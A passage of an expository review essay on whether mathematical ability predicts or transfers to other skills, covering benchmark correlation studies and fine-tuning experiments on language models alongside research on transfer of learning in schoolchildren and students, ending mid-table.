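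Several findings suggest that model scale accounts for much of the agreement. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the logarithm of the computing power used in training accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first dimension. Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for model size. When he adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

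Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. He studied 96 versions of recent models on 12 tests, none of them purely mathematical. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After the adjustment, this factor's share of the tests' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the adjustment's true effect could be zero.

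These adjustments also remove differences in real ability. Newer and larger models score higher partly because they are better at the tasks, so the fall in correlation shows how much of the agreement is associated with size or date, not how much of it is spurious. The adjustments matter most to someone choosing between two models of similar size and age, who can't rely on a correlation that comes mainly from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns of this problem with METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, because its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order.

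Counting related models separately makes a correlation look more certain than it is, because ten versions of Llama 2 that differ only in their final training provide less evidence than ten independent models. It doesn't always make the correlation look stronger, however. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the main factor's share rose to 90.2%.

### When all the scores are high

A test can't predict much if nearly all models get the same score. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2 on a scale like Epoch's. A model with a capability of 130 should score 88.1%, one with 150 should score 99.8%, and one with 160 should score 99.97%. Going from 130 to 150 adds almost 12 percentage points to the score, but going from 150 to 160 adds only about 0.2, and errors in the answer key could hide a much larger difference than that.

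The effect on correlations can be large. If *r* is the correlation in a varied group of models and *u* is the spread of scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower group is about

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout, the correlation of 0.68 between GSM8K and European history would fall to 0.42 if GSM8K scores were half as spread out, and to 0.23 if they were a quarter as spread out. The eight leading models that Chen and colleagues listed scored between 96.0% and 97.8%, while the standard deviation in the 2024 study was 21 points. With so little spread, the expected correlation is only about 0.04. This figure is rough because a one-point difference near the maximum can represent a larger difference in ability than one in the middle.

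Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares base models' scores on short coding tests with their performance as coding agents after further training. On one test, the base models' scores were bunched near the top and could not predict how the agents would rank, even though the agents differed by more than 40 points.

*APTBench* (2025) reports that GSM8K, MATH and other general tests correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with four agentic tests, including SWE-bench Verified. This seems to contradict the strong correlations that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found, but correlations can easily shrink or reverse when the models compared are few or similar. The negative figures therefore aren't good evidence that mathematical skill makes a model a worse agent.

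### Models tuned for mathematics

In the invented table, mathematics scores predict history scores quite well, with a correlation of 0.85. The line that best fits the four models predicts a history score of 71 for a model that scores 79 on word problems. If model A's developer trained it on word problems until its score rose from 41 to 79, and its knowledge of history didn't change, it would still score 45 in history, 26 points below the prediction.

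The prediction fails because it relies on a pattern among the original models, in which those better at mathematics tended to be better at history too. Like Ben, the coached child, model A no longer fits that pattern after its new training.

Real models can specialise too. According to *From Benchmarks to Skills*, the best models on seven of its eight factors were fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their training closely matched the skill. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

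### One ability or many trained together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the strong first dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

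Several results support the idea that language models have a real general capability, which mathematics tests help to measure. Ilić repeatedly split tests at random into two separate groups and found a general factor in each. The models' scores on the two factors had an average correlation of 0.99. In the 2024 study, a composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics had the strongest loading on the general factor of all 12 tests. Arithmetic is also a strong indicator of general intelligence in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that mathematics requires a model to be precise and avoid compounding its errors, and that these qualities help with many other tasks.

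A general score also predicts results on tests that didn't contribute to it. Zhu used the average of 11 tests to predict each of four tests of paid or agentic work, such as multi-step banking tasks. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and size alone. However, the 11 tests always included the other three work tests, so the prediction was partly based on similar tasks.

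None of these results rules out the contingent explanation. If a company improves its data for mathematics, law and coding in the same year, its new model will be better at all three, and any sensible general score will predict them all. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for this view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, though such training might improve other skills too.

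Both explanations are probably partly right. Early language models improved at many tasks just by predicting more text, which would be surprising if every ability required separate work. But if there were only one ability, it would be just as surprising that a second dimension persists. Correlations can't show how much of the agreement each explanation accounts for, since that depends on how other skills change when a developer changes only the mathematics training.

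### When a mathematics score is useful for prediction

A mathematics score is most useful for comparing general-purpose models when the models differ widely in overall strength and the test still separates them. It works better combined with other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five inexpensive tests, including MATH-500 and AIME 2026, predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 4.55 points. The most accurate set of five contained no mathematics test and had a median error of 3.93 points, so the main advantage of including mathematics was its low cost.

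A median error of 4 or 5 points is small enough that we can tell a weak model from a strong one, but it is often too large for choosing between two leading models, and half of the errors are larger. Someone who needs a model for a particular job, such as processing insurance claims, will usually learn more by testing models on a sample of those claims.

GSM8K is now useful mainly for identifying weak models. A general-purpose model that scores 50% is far behind current models in mathematics and probably behind in other subjects too. But some small, cheap models score about 97%, as do the most capable ones, so a score at that level is almost no help in telling them apart.

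## Does learning mathematics improve other reasoning in people? Training and schooling studies

People who are good at mathematics tend to reason well about other things, but they may have reasoned well before they learned any mathematics. To find out whether mathematics itself helps, researchers compare people who learn more of it with similar people who learn less, then test both groups on something else. When learning one thing improves performance on another, psychologists call the effect transfer. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

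### The doctrine of formal discipline

Plato claimed that arithmetical training makes even slow people quicker at other kinds of learning. John Locke wanted people to study mathematics "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures". The idea that studying mathematics trains the mind in general is known as the theory of formal discipline. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, find it in modern documents, including a report to the British government, and write that it has influenced how much mathematics American schools teach.

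The psychologist Edward Thorndike was among the first to test the theory. In 1901, he and Robert Woodworth had people practise tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles. The practice improved their estimates, but helped much less when the shapes or sizes changed. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that a skill carries over only as far as two tasks share elements. On this view, arithmetic should help with shopping, which involves adding prices, but not with judging a political argument.

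In 1924 Thorndike published a comparison of pupils' gains on an intelligence test over a year in which they had studied different combinations of subjects. According to Attridge and Inglis, French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, while the improvements associated with arithmetic, geometry and algebra were barely above zero. Thorndike thought certain subjects seemed to produce good thinkers mainly because good thinkers chose them. His own comparison had a related weakness, because he didn't assign pupils to subjects. But if mathematics greatly improved general reasoning, a year of it should have raised scores by more than that.

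### Near and far in several directions

Researchers who disagree about far transfer often mean different things by "far". In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to clarify the term by listing the ways a new task can differ from the original lesson. Six of these concern the context, and the table applies them to a pupil who has just had a written lesson on calculating prices.

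| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another arithmetic topic | History |
| Place | The same classroom | A street market |
| Time | The same day | Years later |
| Purpose | A school exercise | Earning a living |
| Company | Working alone | Dealing with a customer |
| Form | Written problems | Spoken problems |

Three more dimensions describe the content: what the pupil learned, such as a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of method; and how much the pupil has to remember. A pupil told to use yesterday's method only has to carry it out, while a pupil who isn't told must also recall the method and recognise that it applies.

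These distinctions matter because a skill can fail to transfer even within one subject. A child may calculate prices correctly at a market stall but not on a school worksheet. Both tasks are arithmetic, but they differ in place, purpose and form.

### Recognising the same problem in a new form

In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied whether people recognise when something they know applies to a new problem. They used a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour gets the full dose.

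About 10% of people found this solution unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. His army would set off mines if it all marched along one road, so he sends small groups along different roads, timed to arrive together. About 30% of the people who had read the story solved the tumour puzzle. When the researchers told them that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

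Many people therefore understood the general's strategy well enough to use it but didn't think of it. More people used it without being prompted after comparing two stories with the same solution, which probably drew their attention to what the stories shared.

In 1989 Miriam Bassok and Holyoak looked for the same kind of transfer between school subjects. One group of students learned about arithmetic progressions, in which a number grows by the same amount at each step. Another learned about constant acceleration, in which speed grows by the same amount every second. The mathematics is identical in both. If the first row of a theatre has 20 seats and each row has 2 more than the one before, the tenth row has 20 + 9 × 2 = 38 seats. A car that starts at 20 metres per second and gains 2 metres per second every second reaches 38 metres per second after nine seconds.

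Roughly 70% of the students who had learned the algebra applied their method to the physics problems without prompting, but only about 10% of those who had learned the physics applied theirs to the algebra problems. The algebra lessons had covered many kinds of quantity, so students could treat speed as another quantity that grows in steps. The physics students had learned their equations as facts about moving objects, so they rarely applied them to problems about things like rows of seats.

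This is good evidence that mathematics can transfer to another subject. But the physics problems required the same calculation the algebra students had learned, so the result fits Thorndike's theory of common elements. It isn't evidence that algebra would help with problems with a different structure.

### Market sums and school sums

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether arithmetic skills carry over between work and school. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in Indian markets and 471 schoolchildren who had never handled sales.

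In the first study, researchers posing as customers visited 201 working children in Kolkata. They asked for unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees. The child had to work out the total, 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, then give change from a 200-rupee note. In three such purchases, 95%, 97% and 98% of the children got the amount right by their second try, mostly by calculating in their heads.

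The researchers then gave the same children a standard Indian school test. Only 54% could do two-digit subtraction, and only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although 87% had stayed in school through the grade that teaches division. The children still struggled when the problems were read aloud, and only 3% solved a spoken division problem.

The children probably couldn't have relied only on memorised prices, because the quantities were unusual. In a second study, with 400 working children in Delhi, the researchers also changed the prices in imaginary sales. When a child's usual goods had a new price, 88% answered correctly, compared with 96% at the usual price. With two goods, one of them unfamiliar, 69% did. The children could do sums beyond those they did every day, but they were less accurate as the problems became less familiar.

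Motivation doesn't explain the results either. The researchers randomly offered some of the Delhi children 10 rupees for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference. In a third study, also in Delhi, encouragement reduced the working children's stress but didn't improve their subtraction.

The schoolchildren showed the opposite pattern in some of the tests (see the next table). The table combines figures from the second and third studies, which tested different children.

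| Task in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Imaginary sales, with paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Giving correct change, in a real market or a timed pretend one without paper | 85% | 10% |
| Market word problem without paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, a boy named Vishal takes 200 rupees to market, where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the task is to find how much he has left. He pays 45 rupees for the peas and 18 for the tomatoes, so the answer is 137 rupees. Schoolchildren were familiar with word problems and working children with such purchases, so the researchers expected neither group to find the task strange.

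The second row of the table complicates this conclusion, because schoolchildren did better than working children on imaginary sales when they could write. They evidently could connect their arithmetic to a story about a shop, but they had trouble doing several steps quickly in their heads because they relied on slow written methods. Some turned multiplications such as 24 × 8 into a long addition or even tally marks, and on average a child wrote 102 numbers and 22 operations on the sheets. Such methods can produce the right answer, but they are too slow to use while a customer waits.

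The gap between 98% and 32% for the Kolkata children also overstates the effect of a concrete setting. The purchases required multiplication, addition and subtraction, while the 32% is for long division. The fairest comparison comes from the third study, in which the researchers randomly varied whether a problem mentioned real objects and kept the numbers the same. Working children solved 72% of the concrete additions and multiplications and 64% of the abstract ones, while schoolchildren solved 73% and 78%. The effects go in opposite directions, which Banerjee and colleagues consider consistent with the two groups having learned arithmetic in different settings, but the differences are only 8 and 5 points.

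The researchers also marked answers more generously in the Delhi markets. Sellers there often round prices, so if the exact price was 35.5 rupees, the researchers accepted several answers, including 30 and 40. They applied the same rule in the pretend market, so it can't explain why the schoolchildren did so badly there, but it may explain some of the difference between the working children's market and school results.

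Comparing the two groups can't show how much market work or schooling caused the difference, because nobody assigned the children to markets or schools at random. The schoolchildren in the second study had completed about one more grade, and families that send a child to work may differ in many other ways. Comparing the working children with each other avoids some of these problems. Those still attending school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal. If school arithmetic transferred easily to market arithmetic, they should have done better on both.

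Banerjee and colleagues think abstract problems lead working children to abandon methods they use successfully. In the market, many children worked out products such as 11 × 43 by adding 43 to 10 × 43. None of the Delhi children used paper in the market, but 58% used it for abstract problems, where they tried to follow school procedures they had never mastered.

### A year of advanced mathematics

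Attridge and Inglis studied reasoning from "if" statements, which requires no arithmetic. They tested 44 students in England near the beginning and end of their first year of A-level mathematics, an optional course that most students start at 16, and compared them with 38 students who were taking English literature but not mathematics. Both groups judged 32 inferences about letters and numbers. The table shows the four kinds of inference, using the rule "if the letter is T, then the number is 7", and how the mathematics students' answers changed.

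| Given | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? | Mathematics students after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is T | The number is 7 | Yes | Accepted it more often |
| The letter is not T | The number is not 7 | No | Accepted it less often |
| The number is 7 | The letter is T | No | Accepted it less often |
| The number is not 7 | The letter is not T | Yes | Accepted it less often |

The first three changes are improvements, but the fourth is a change for the worse, because if the letter were T, the number would have to be 7, so when the number isn't 7, the letter can't be T. Overall, the mathematics students' answers moved towards formal logic by about half a standard deviation. The literature students showed no significant change.

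Attridge and Inglis conclude that the students had come to treat an "if" statement as irrelevant unless its first part was true. Solving equations could plausibly teach this, because a student assumes one line and works out what follows from it. Working backwards from a false conclusion becomes important only with certain kinds of proof, which the course didn't teach. It didn't teach logic either, and only one of the 929 questions in three years of examinations contained an explicit "if … then" sentence. So the students had apparently picked up a habit from mathematics and applied it to problems about letters, even where it gave wrong answers.

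The researchers also looked for wider changes, using a test of finding patterns in shapes and three trick questions that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. The mathematics students' average on the pattern test rose from 9.6 to 10.6 out of 18, and the literature students' from 6.9 to 7.3. The two groups' changes did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either test. Changes on these tests didn't predict who changed most on the "if" statements.

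With only 82 students, the study could easily have missed a small general benefit. Its evidence for a specific benefit is better, because each student took the same tests twice, so initial differences alone can't explain the change. But the students chose their subjects, and those who chose mathematics already scored higher on the pattern test and the trick questions. They might have developed differently over the year whatever they studied. The mathematics was also well beyond elementary level, so a child who practises word problems wouldn't necessarily pick up the same habit.

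Even direct teaching of logic may not carry over easily. In a 1986 experiment, Patricia Cheng and colleagues gave people 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" statements. Attridge and Inglis report that the training did not significantly improve performance on a set of puzzles that depended on that logic, although they doubt that the puzzles tested it well.

### Comparing students with professors

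Larger differences appear when researchers compare people with very different amounts of training. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave the same set of puzzles to 167 students at an Australian university and 30 academics in the mathematical sciences. The students ranged from those with weak school results taking a compulsory mathematics course to second-year students taking an advanced one.

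In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to know, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Anne is married. Only 19% of the least-trained group answered correctly, compared with 53% of the academics.

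On a puzzle about two drivers racing 100 miles, the figures were 16% and 73%. One driver goes 50 miles per hour throughout, while the other drives the first half of the distance at 45 and the second at 55. The second driver loses narrowly because the slow half adds more time than the fast half saves. This puzzle is elementary mathematics, so it is weaker evidence of transfer than the one about Anne. The groups did not differ significantly on a question about how much daily birth figures vary in large and small hospitals. Cresswell and Speelman point out that this question depends on knowledge of statistical sampling, which not all mathematicians study.

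Cresswell and Speelman acknowledge that selection could explain all of their results. People who are already good at such puzzles may be more likely to choose advanced mathematics and stay in it. This explanation fits well with their finding that first-year students on the advanced course did about as well overall as the academics, who had studied mathematics for many more years. If training were the main cause, the academics should have done better, unless the benefit comes early or the puzzles were too easy to reveal it.

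The study by Attridge and Inglis found much smaller differences, but it is better evidence about the effect of mathematics. A study that tests everyone only once can't show whether mathematics changed people's reasoning or they already reasoned that way.

### Chess, music and memory training

Researchers have often used random assignment, which solves the problem of selection, to test activities that seem likely to train the mind. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews experiments with children on chess, music and working-memory exercises. Chess seems a promising way to make children cleverer because chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability.

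The experiments support this less strongly than their average results suggest. Children who learned chess gained an average of 0.34 standard deviations more than other children on academic and cognitive tests. The figures were 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory training. But many of the experiments compared the trained children with others who did nothing special. Children who start an exciting new activity may try harder on the tests, or expect to do better, whatever the activity teaches them.

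To allow for this, some researchers gave the comparison group a different activity. In those studies, the benefit shrank to 0.03 for music and 0.05 for memory training, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. Only one chess study had such a comparison, and it found an effect of 0.10. Children who practised one kind of memory task still improved on others (near transfer) by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever comparison group the researchers used.

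Gobet and Sala later combined 14 meta-analyses of cognitive training, including video games and exercise games, with almost 22,000 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before corrections. It was zero when they counted only studies whose comparison group had its own activity and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also found no sign that the effect differed between kinds of training by more than chance would produce, and concluded that far-transfer effects of cognitive training "do not exist".

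Many researchers in the field disagree, and 48 of them argued in 2019 that the training programmes and methods differ too much for such comparisons to be meaningful. Gobet and Sala reply that real differences between programmes would have produced extra variation in the results. Their reply is strong for the kinds of training they reviewed.

The reviews of training experiments don't settle whether learning mathematics improves other reasoning, because none of the experiments taught mathematics. Most of the programmes were also fairly short, while children study mathematics for a decade or more. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of school raises scores on reasoning tests, so some forms of education have wide effects. The reviews do undermine one argument for formal discipline, that any demanding mental activity strengthens a general ability to think, since chess is demanding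 and there is no good evidence that it has this effect.

### From word problems to reading, and back

Two recent randomised studies found transfer between mathematics and reading. One, which Lynn Fuchs and colleagues published in 2024, is especially relevant because it included lessons on solving word problems. The children were second graders who had difficulty with both word problems and reading comprehension. The researchers randomly assigned them to lessons on word problems, lessons on reading or their normal schooling, according to LDbase's *Vanderbilt University Learning Disabilities Innovation Hub*. The lessons were one-to-one, with 45 half-hour sessions over 15 weeks. The data cover 207 children, according to the study's codebook, *Transfer between Reading Comprehension and Word-Problem Solving* (2024).

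Both kinds of lesson taught children to recognise how a text is organised, for example as a comparison or as cause and effect. Children need this skill to see that "Tom has five more marbles than Joe" relates two quantities, and it also helps them follow a passage that compares frogs with toads.

What Works Clearinghouse's *Transfer between reading comprehension and word-problem solving among children with learning difficulty* (2026), a US government review of a study, covers the 137 children who had either word-problem lessons or normal schooling. The Clearinghouse gave the study its highest rating for design. Three weeks after the lessons ended, the children who had them averaged 8.8 points on a word-problem test, compared with 3.2 for the others. They also did better at summarising the key information in ordinary texts (25.0 against 13.3) and retelling it (29.0 against 21.9).

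Transfer also occurred from reading to math. Gilbert and Kim (2026) report in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* that the reading lessons improved reading by about one standard deviation and word-problem solving by about half a standard deviation.

So teaching children to solve elementary word problems can improve something other than mathematics. But the lessons deliberately taught a skill that the reading tests also required, and 45 sessions of individual attention are very different from ordinary practice. The comparison children had no extra sessions, a weakness that Sala and Gobet found in many studies of chess and music. This probably matters less here, because enthusiasm alone is unlikely to double a child's score for summarising a text. The tests also measured reading rather than general reasoning.

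Gilbert and Kim's own study followed a larger group for longer. Children read about science and social studies in lessons that built up connected vocabulary and ideas. Thirty American schools were randomly assigned to teach either the full programme, from first to third grade, or only the third-grade part. Among 2,073 pupils, the full programme raised third-grade reading scores by 0.13 standard deviations and fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.14. The mathematics tests took place 14 months after the programme ended.

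Gilbert and Kim then estimated how much of the effect on mathematics came through reading. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier scores, those who scored one standard deviation higher in reading in third grade scored 0.56 standard deviations higher in mathematics a year later. Multiplying this by the 0.13 gain in reading gives 0.07, half of the total effect of 0.14.

The total effect is well supported because the schools were assigned at random. The split into halves is less certain because the gains in reading were not. A child with a better memory might improve at both subjects, and some of the effect of memory would then be counted as an effect of reading. Gilbert and Kim adjusted for first-grade scores in both subjects, which removes part of this problem, but they say half may be an upper limit.

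This transfer runs from reading to mathematics, so it isn't evidence that mathematics improves anything else. It may not be very far transfer either, because the state's mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems, and its published examples include no bare sums. A child who reads better will understand more of the questions, just as the children in earlier studies did better when researchers spelled out how the quantities were related. Gilbert and Kim had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't check whether pupils had also improved at calculation.

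Another trial suggests that reading lessons don't always help with calculation. *Interventions for children and adolescents with specific learning disability and co-occurring disorders* describes an experiment with 277 American first graders who had trouble reading words. Some were tutored in reading, some in both reading and arithmetic, and the rest had normal schooling. Reading tutoring alone did not raise calculation scores above those of the normal-schooling group, while the combined tutoring raised them by 0.60 standard deviations. The reading lessons covered spelling, sounding out words and reading fluently, which are little use for calculation.

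### When a skill carries over

In all these studies, transfer was most likely when the new task required something specific that people had practised. The algebra students could reuse a whole method, Fuchs's pupils a way of organising a text, and the A-level students a habit of reasoning forwards from an assumption. Thorndike's theory explains these cases well if its common elements can include ways of thinking as well as particular facts or sums.

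A shared element isn't enough if people don't notice it. Most of Gick and Holyoak's readers needed to be told that the story about the general was relevant. Banerjee and colleagues also gave their working children hints, suggesting that they imagine an abstract problem as a sale or round the numbers, but the hints had no significant effect. Hints may have helped Gick and Holyoak's readers because they had just seen the complete solution and only had to apply it to rays. A child who is told to treat a subtraction as a sale still has to convert the problem and calculate the answer, and may not trust the result.

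Teaching the connection between intuitive and symbolic mathematics over a longer period seems to work better. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Delhi in which mathematical games lastingly improved preschool children's intuitive sense of number but gave them no advantage when they began formal arithmetic at school. In two later trials, children played games that alternated between intuitive and symbolic versions of the same ideas and made lasting gains in both.

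A child who learns to solve word problems can therefore be expected to do better on similar problems, and perhaps at reading texts with a similar structure if the lessons drew attention to that structure. There is much less reason to expect better reasoning about unrelated subjects. These experiments don't rule that out, because none randomly assigned some children to several more years of elementary mathematics than others and then tested their general reasoning. Such an experiment would be very hard to run, since few parents would agree to have their child randomly assigned to go without arithmetic lessons.

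## Does training a model on mathematics improve it elsewhere? Controlled experiments

Researchers can copy a language model, train one copy on mathematics, leave the other alone and test both on other subjects. This experiment would be almost impossible with children. Because the copies start out identical, any difference in their scores must come from the training or from the way the tests measure its effects.

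The first results were mostly disappointing. In 2024, *Math for AI* found that fine-tuning on benchmark-style problems did not significantly improve models across a broad range of other reasoning tasks, though training them further to predict a large amount of mathematical text helped with more of those tasks. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that training on short worked solutions often made models worse at other reasoning, while training on solutions with long written reasoning or using reinforcement learning made them better.

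### One model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 existing open models trained to reason. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming and science), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). The detailed results include nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked answers, and six trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. Gains carried over to other reasoning in eight of the fine-tuned models and all six reinforcement-learning models. On tasks that need little reasoning, the measure of transfer was negative for all nine fine-tuned models and positive for five of the other six.

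The audit can't show that the training method caused this difference. All six reinforcement-learning models started as base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned ones started from versions that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose. The two models with the most transfer to other reasoning had also trained on subjects besides mathematics, such as chemistry and business.

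Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with both methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on solutions with long reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem 16 times. The table gives the percentage scores.

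| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| *Other reasoning* | | | |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
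| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| *Little reasoning* | | | |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered seven of the twelve. One reason may be that the fine-tuned model picked up its teacher's style of writing out its reasoning and used it everywhere. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the fine-tuned model's reply differed from the base model's top predictions, compared with 14 after reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

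### Recalculating the Transferability Index

To summarise such results in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts with the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

The index compares the average relative gain outside mathematics with the average in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100% × (average gain outside mathematics) / (average gain in mathematics)

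An index of 50% means that scores outside mathematics rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. Huan and colleagues count any value above zero as transfer.

For the reinforcement-learning model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the other reasoning tests they are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, an average of 148%. The index is therefore 148/176, or about 84%. The paper reports 79.6%, which comes from using gains in percentage points (20.8 outside mathematics and 26.2 in it) instead of relative gains.

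Most of that 84% comes from one test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the average gain on other reasoning is 26%, and the index falls to 15%. The next table shows how much the result depends on this test and on the kind of gain.

| Training | Relative gains, four tests | Relative gains, without ACPBench | Percentage points, without ACPBench |
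|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 84% | 15% | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86% | −0.5% | 4% |

Relative gains give great weight to tests with low starting scores. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as 100%, but a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20%. Low starting scores on AIME inflate the mathematics average in the same way, so the 15% figure may be too low, and the figure based on percentage points is a useful check. Both calculations show some transfer from reinforcement learning and almost none from supervised fine-tuning when ACPBench is excluded, but the two methods look equally good when it is included.

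Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also inflate the index when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on solutions without long reasoning. It improved much less at mathematics, by an average of 18%, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5%, the highest in the experiment.

The starting score on ACPBench, about 10%, is doubtful because the researchers used only its multiple-choice questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the same untrained model and got 54.3%. After reinforcement learning on nearly the same problems, it scored 66.1%, close to the 65.4% in the earlier study. Since only the untrained scores differ much, most of the original gain probably came from how the first study prompted the untrained model or read its answers. In the later study,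 the same four tests of other reasoning give an index of about 20%, even with ACPBench included.

### Where a model writes its answer

A program usually marks these tests by searching the model's text for its answer. Developers often train models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, using a standard formatting command, and many marking programs look for that box. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested how much of the apparent transfer comes from models learning to use the box.

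Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics raised its score on 500 questions from a science test by 30.6 points when the scoring program read only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points when the program accepted both boxed and unboxed answers. For example, one multiple-choice question from the test asks for Anna's average speed over 100 metres. The base model correctly ended with "B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. A program that reads only the box marks the base model's answer wrong even though both models chose B.

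Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with marking programs from public code and 4.0 points with the more flexible program, so 82% of the larger gain was in format. When language models read the answers instead, format's share was 77%.

These percentages depend on the program and the model. With a public program that also looks for letters in the text, 56% of the gain came from format. For a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, only 2% did, mainly because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. Lyu also generated new answers instead of re-marking published ones, so the 82% isn't an estimate for any published result.

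But published results are open to the same error. Of the 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics that Lyu surveyed, at least 13 relied on extracting answers from text. For example, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on mathematics improved scores on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Researchers can check such a claim with little effort by scoring the stored answers again with a second program.

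Format can exaggerate losses too. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions, and its score on a science test fell from 42.2% to exactly zero. A model that had forgotten its science could still get some answers right by guessing, so the zero suggests that the scoring program found no usable answers, perhaps because the model was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. The model's scores did not fall on two other tests, where the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each option instead of requiring a written answer.

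### Opposite effects from the same problems

Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two models on about 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study. The models were the Qwen3-14B base model and a version of Google's Gemma-3-12B that already followed instructions. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows the change in points on some of the tests.

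| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | +11.2 | +4.4 |
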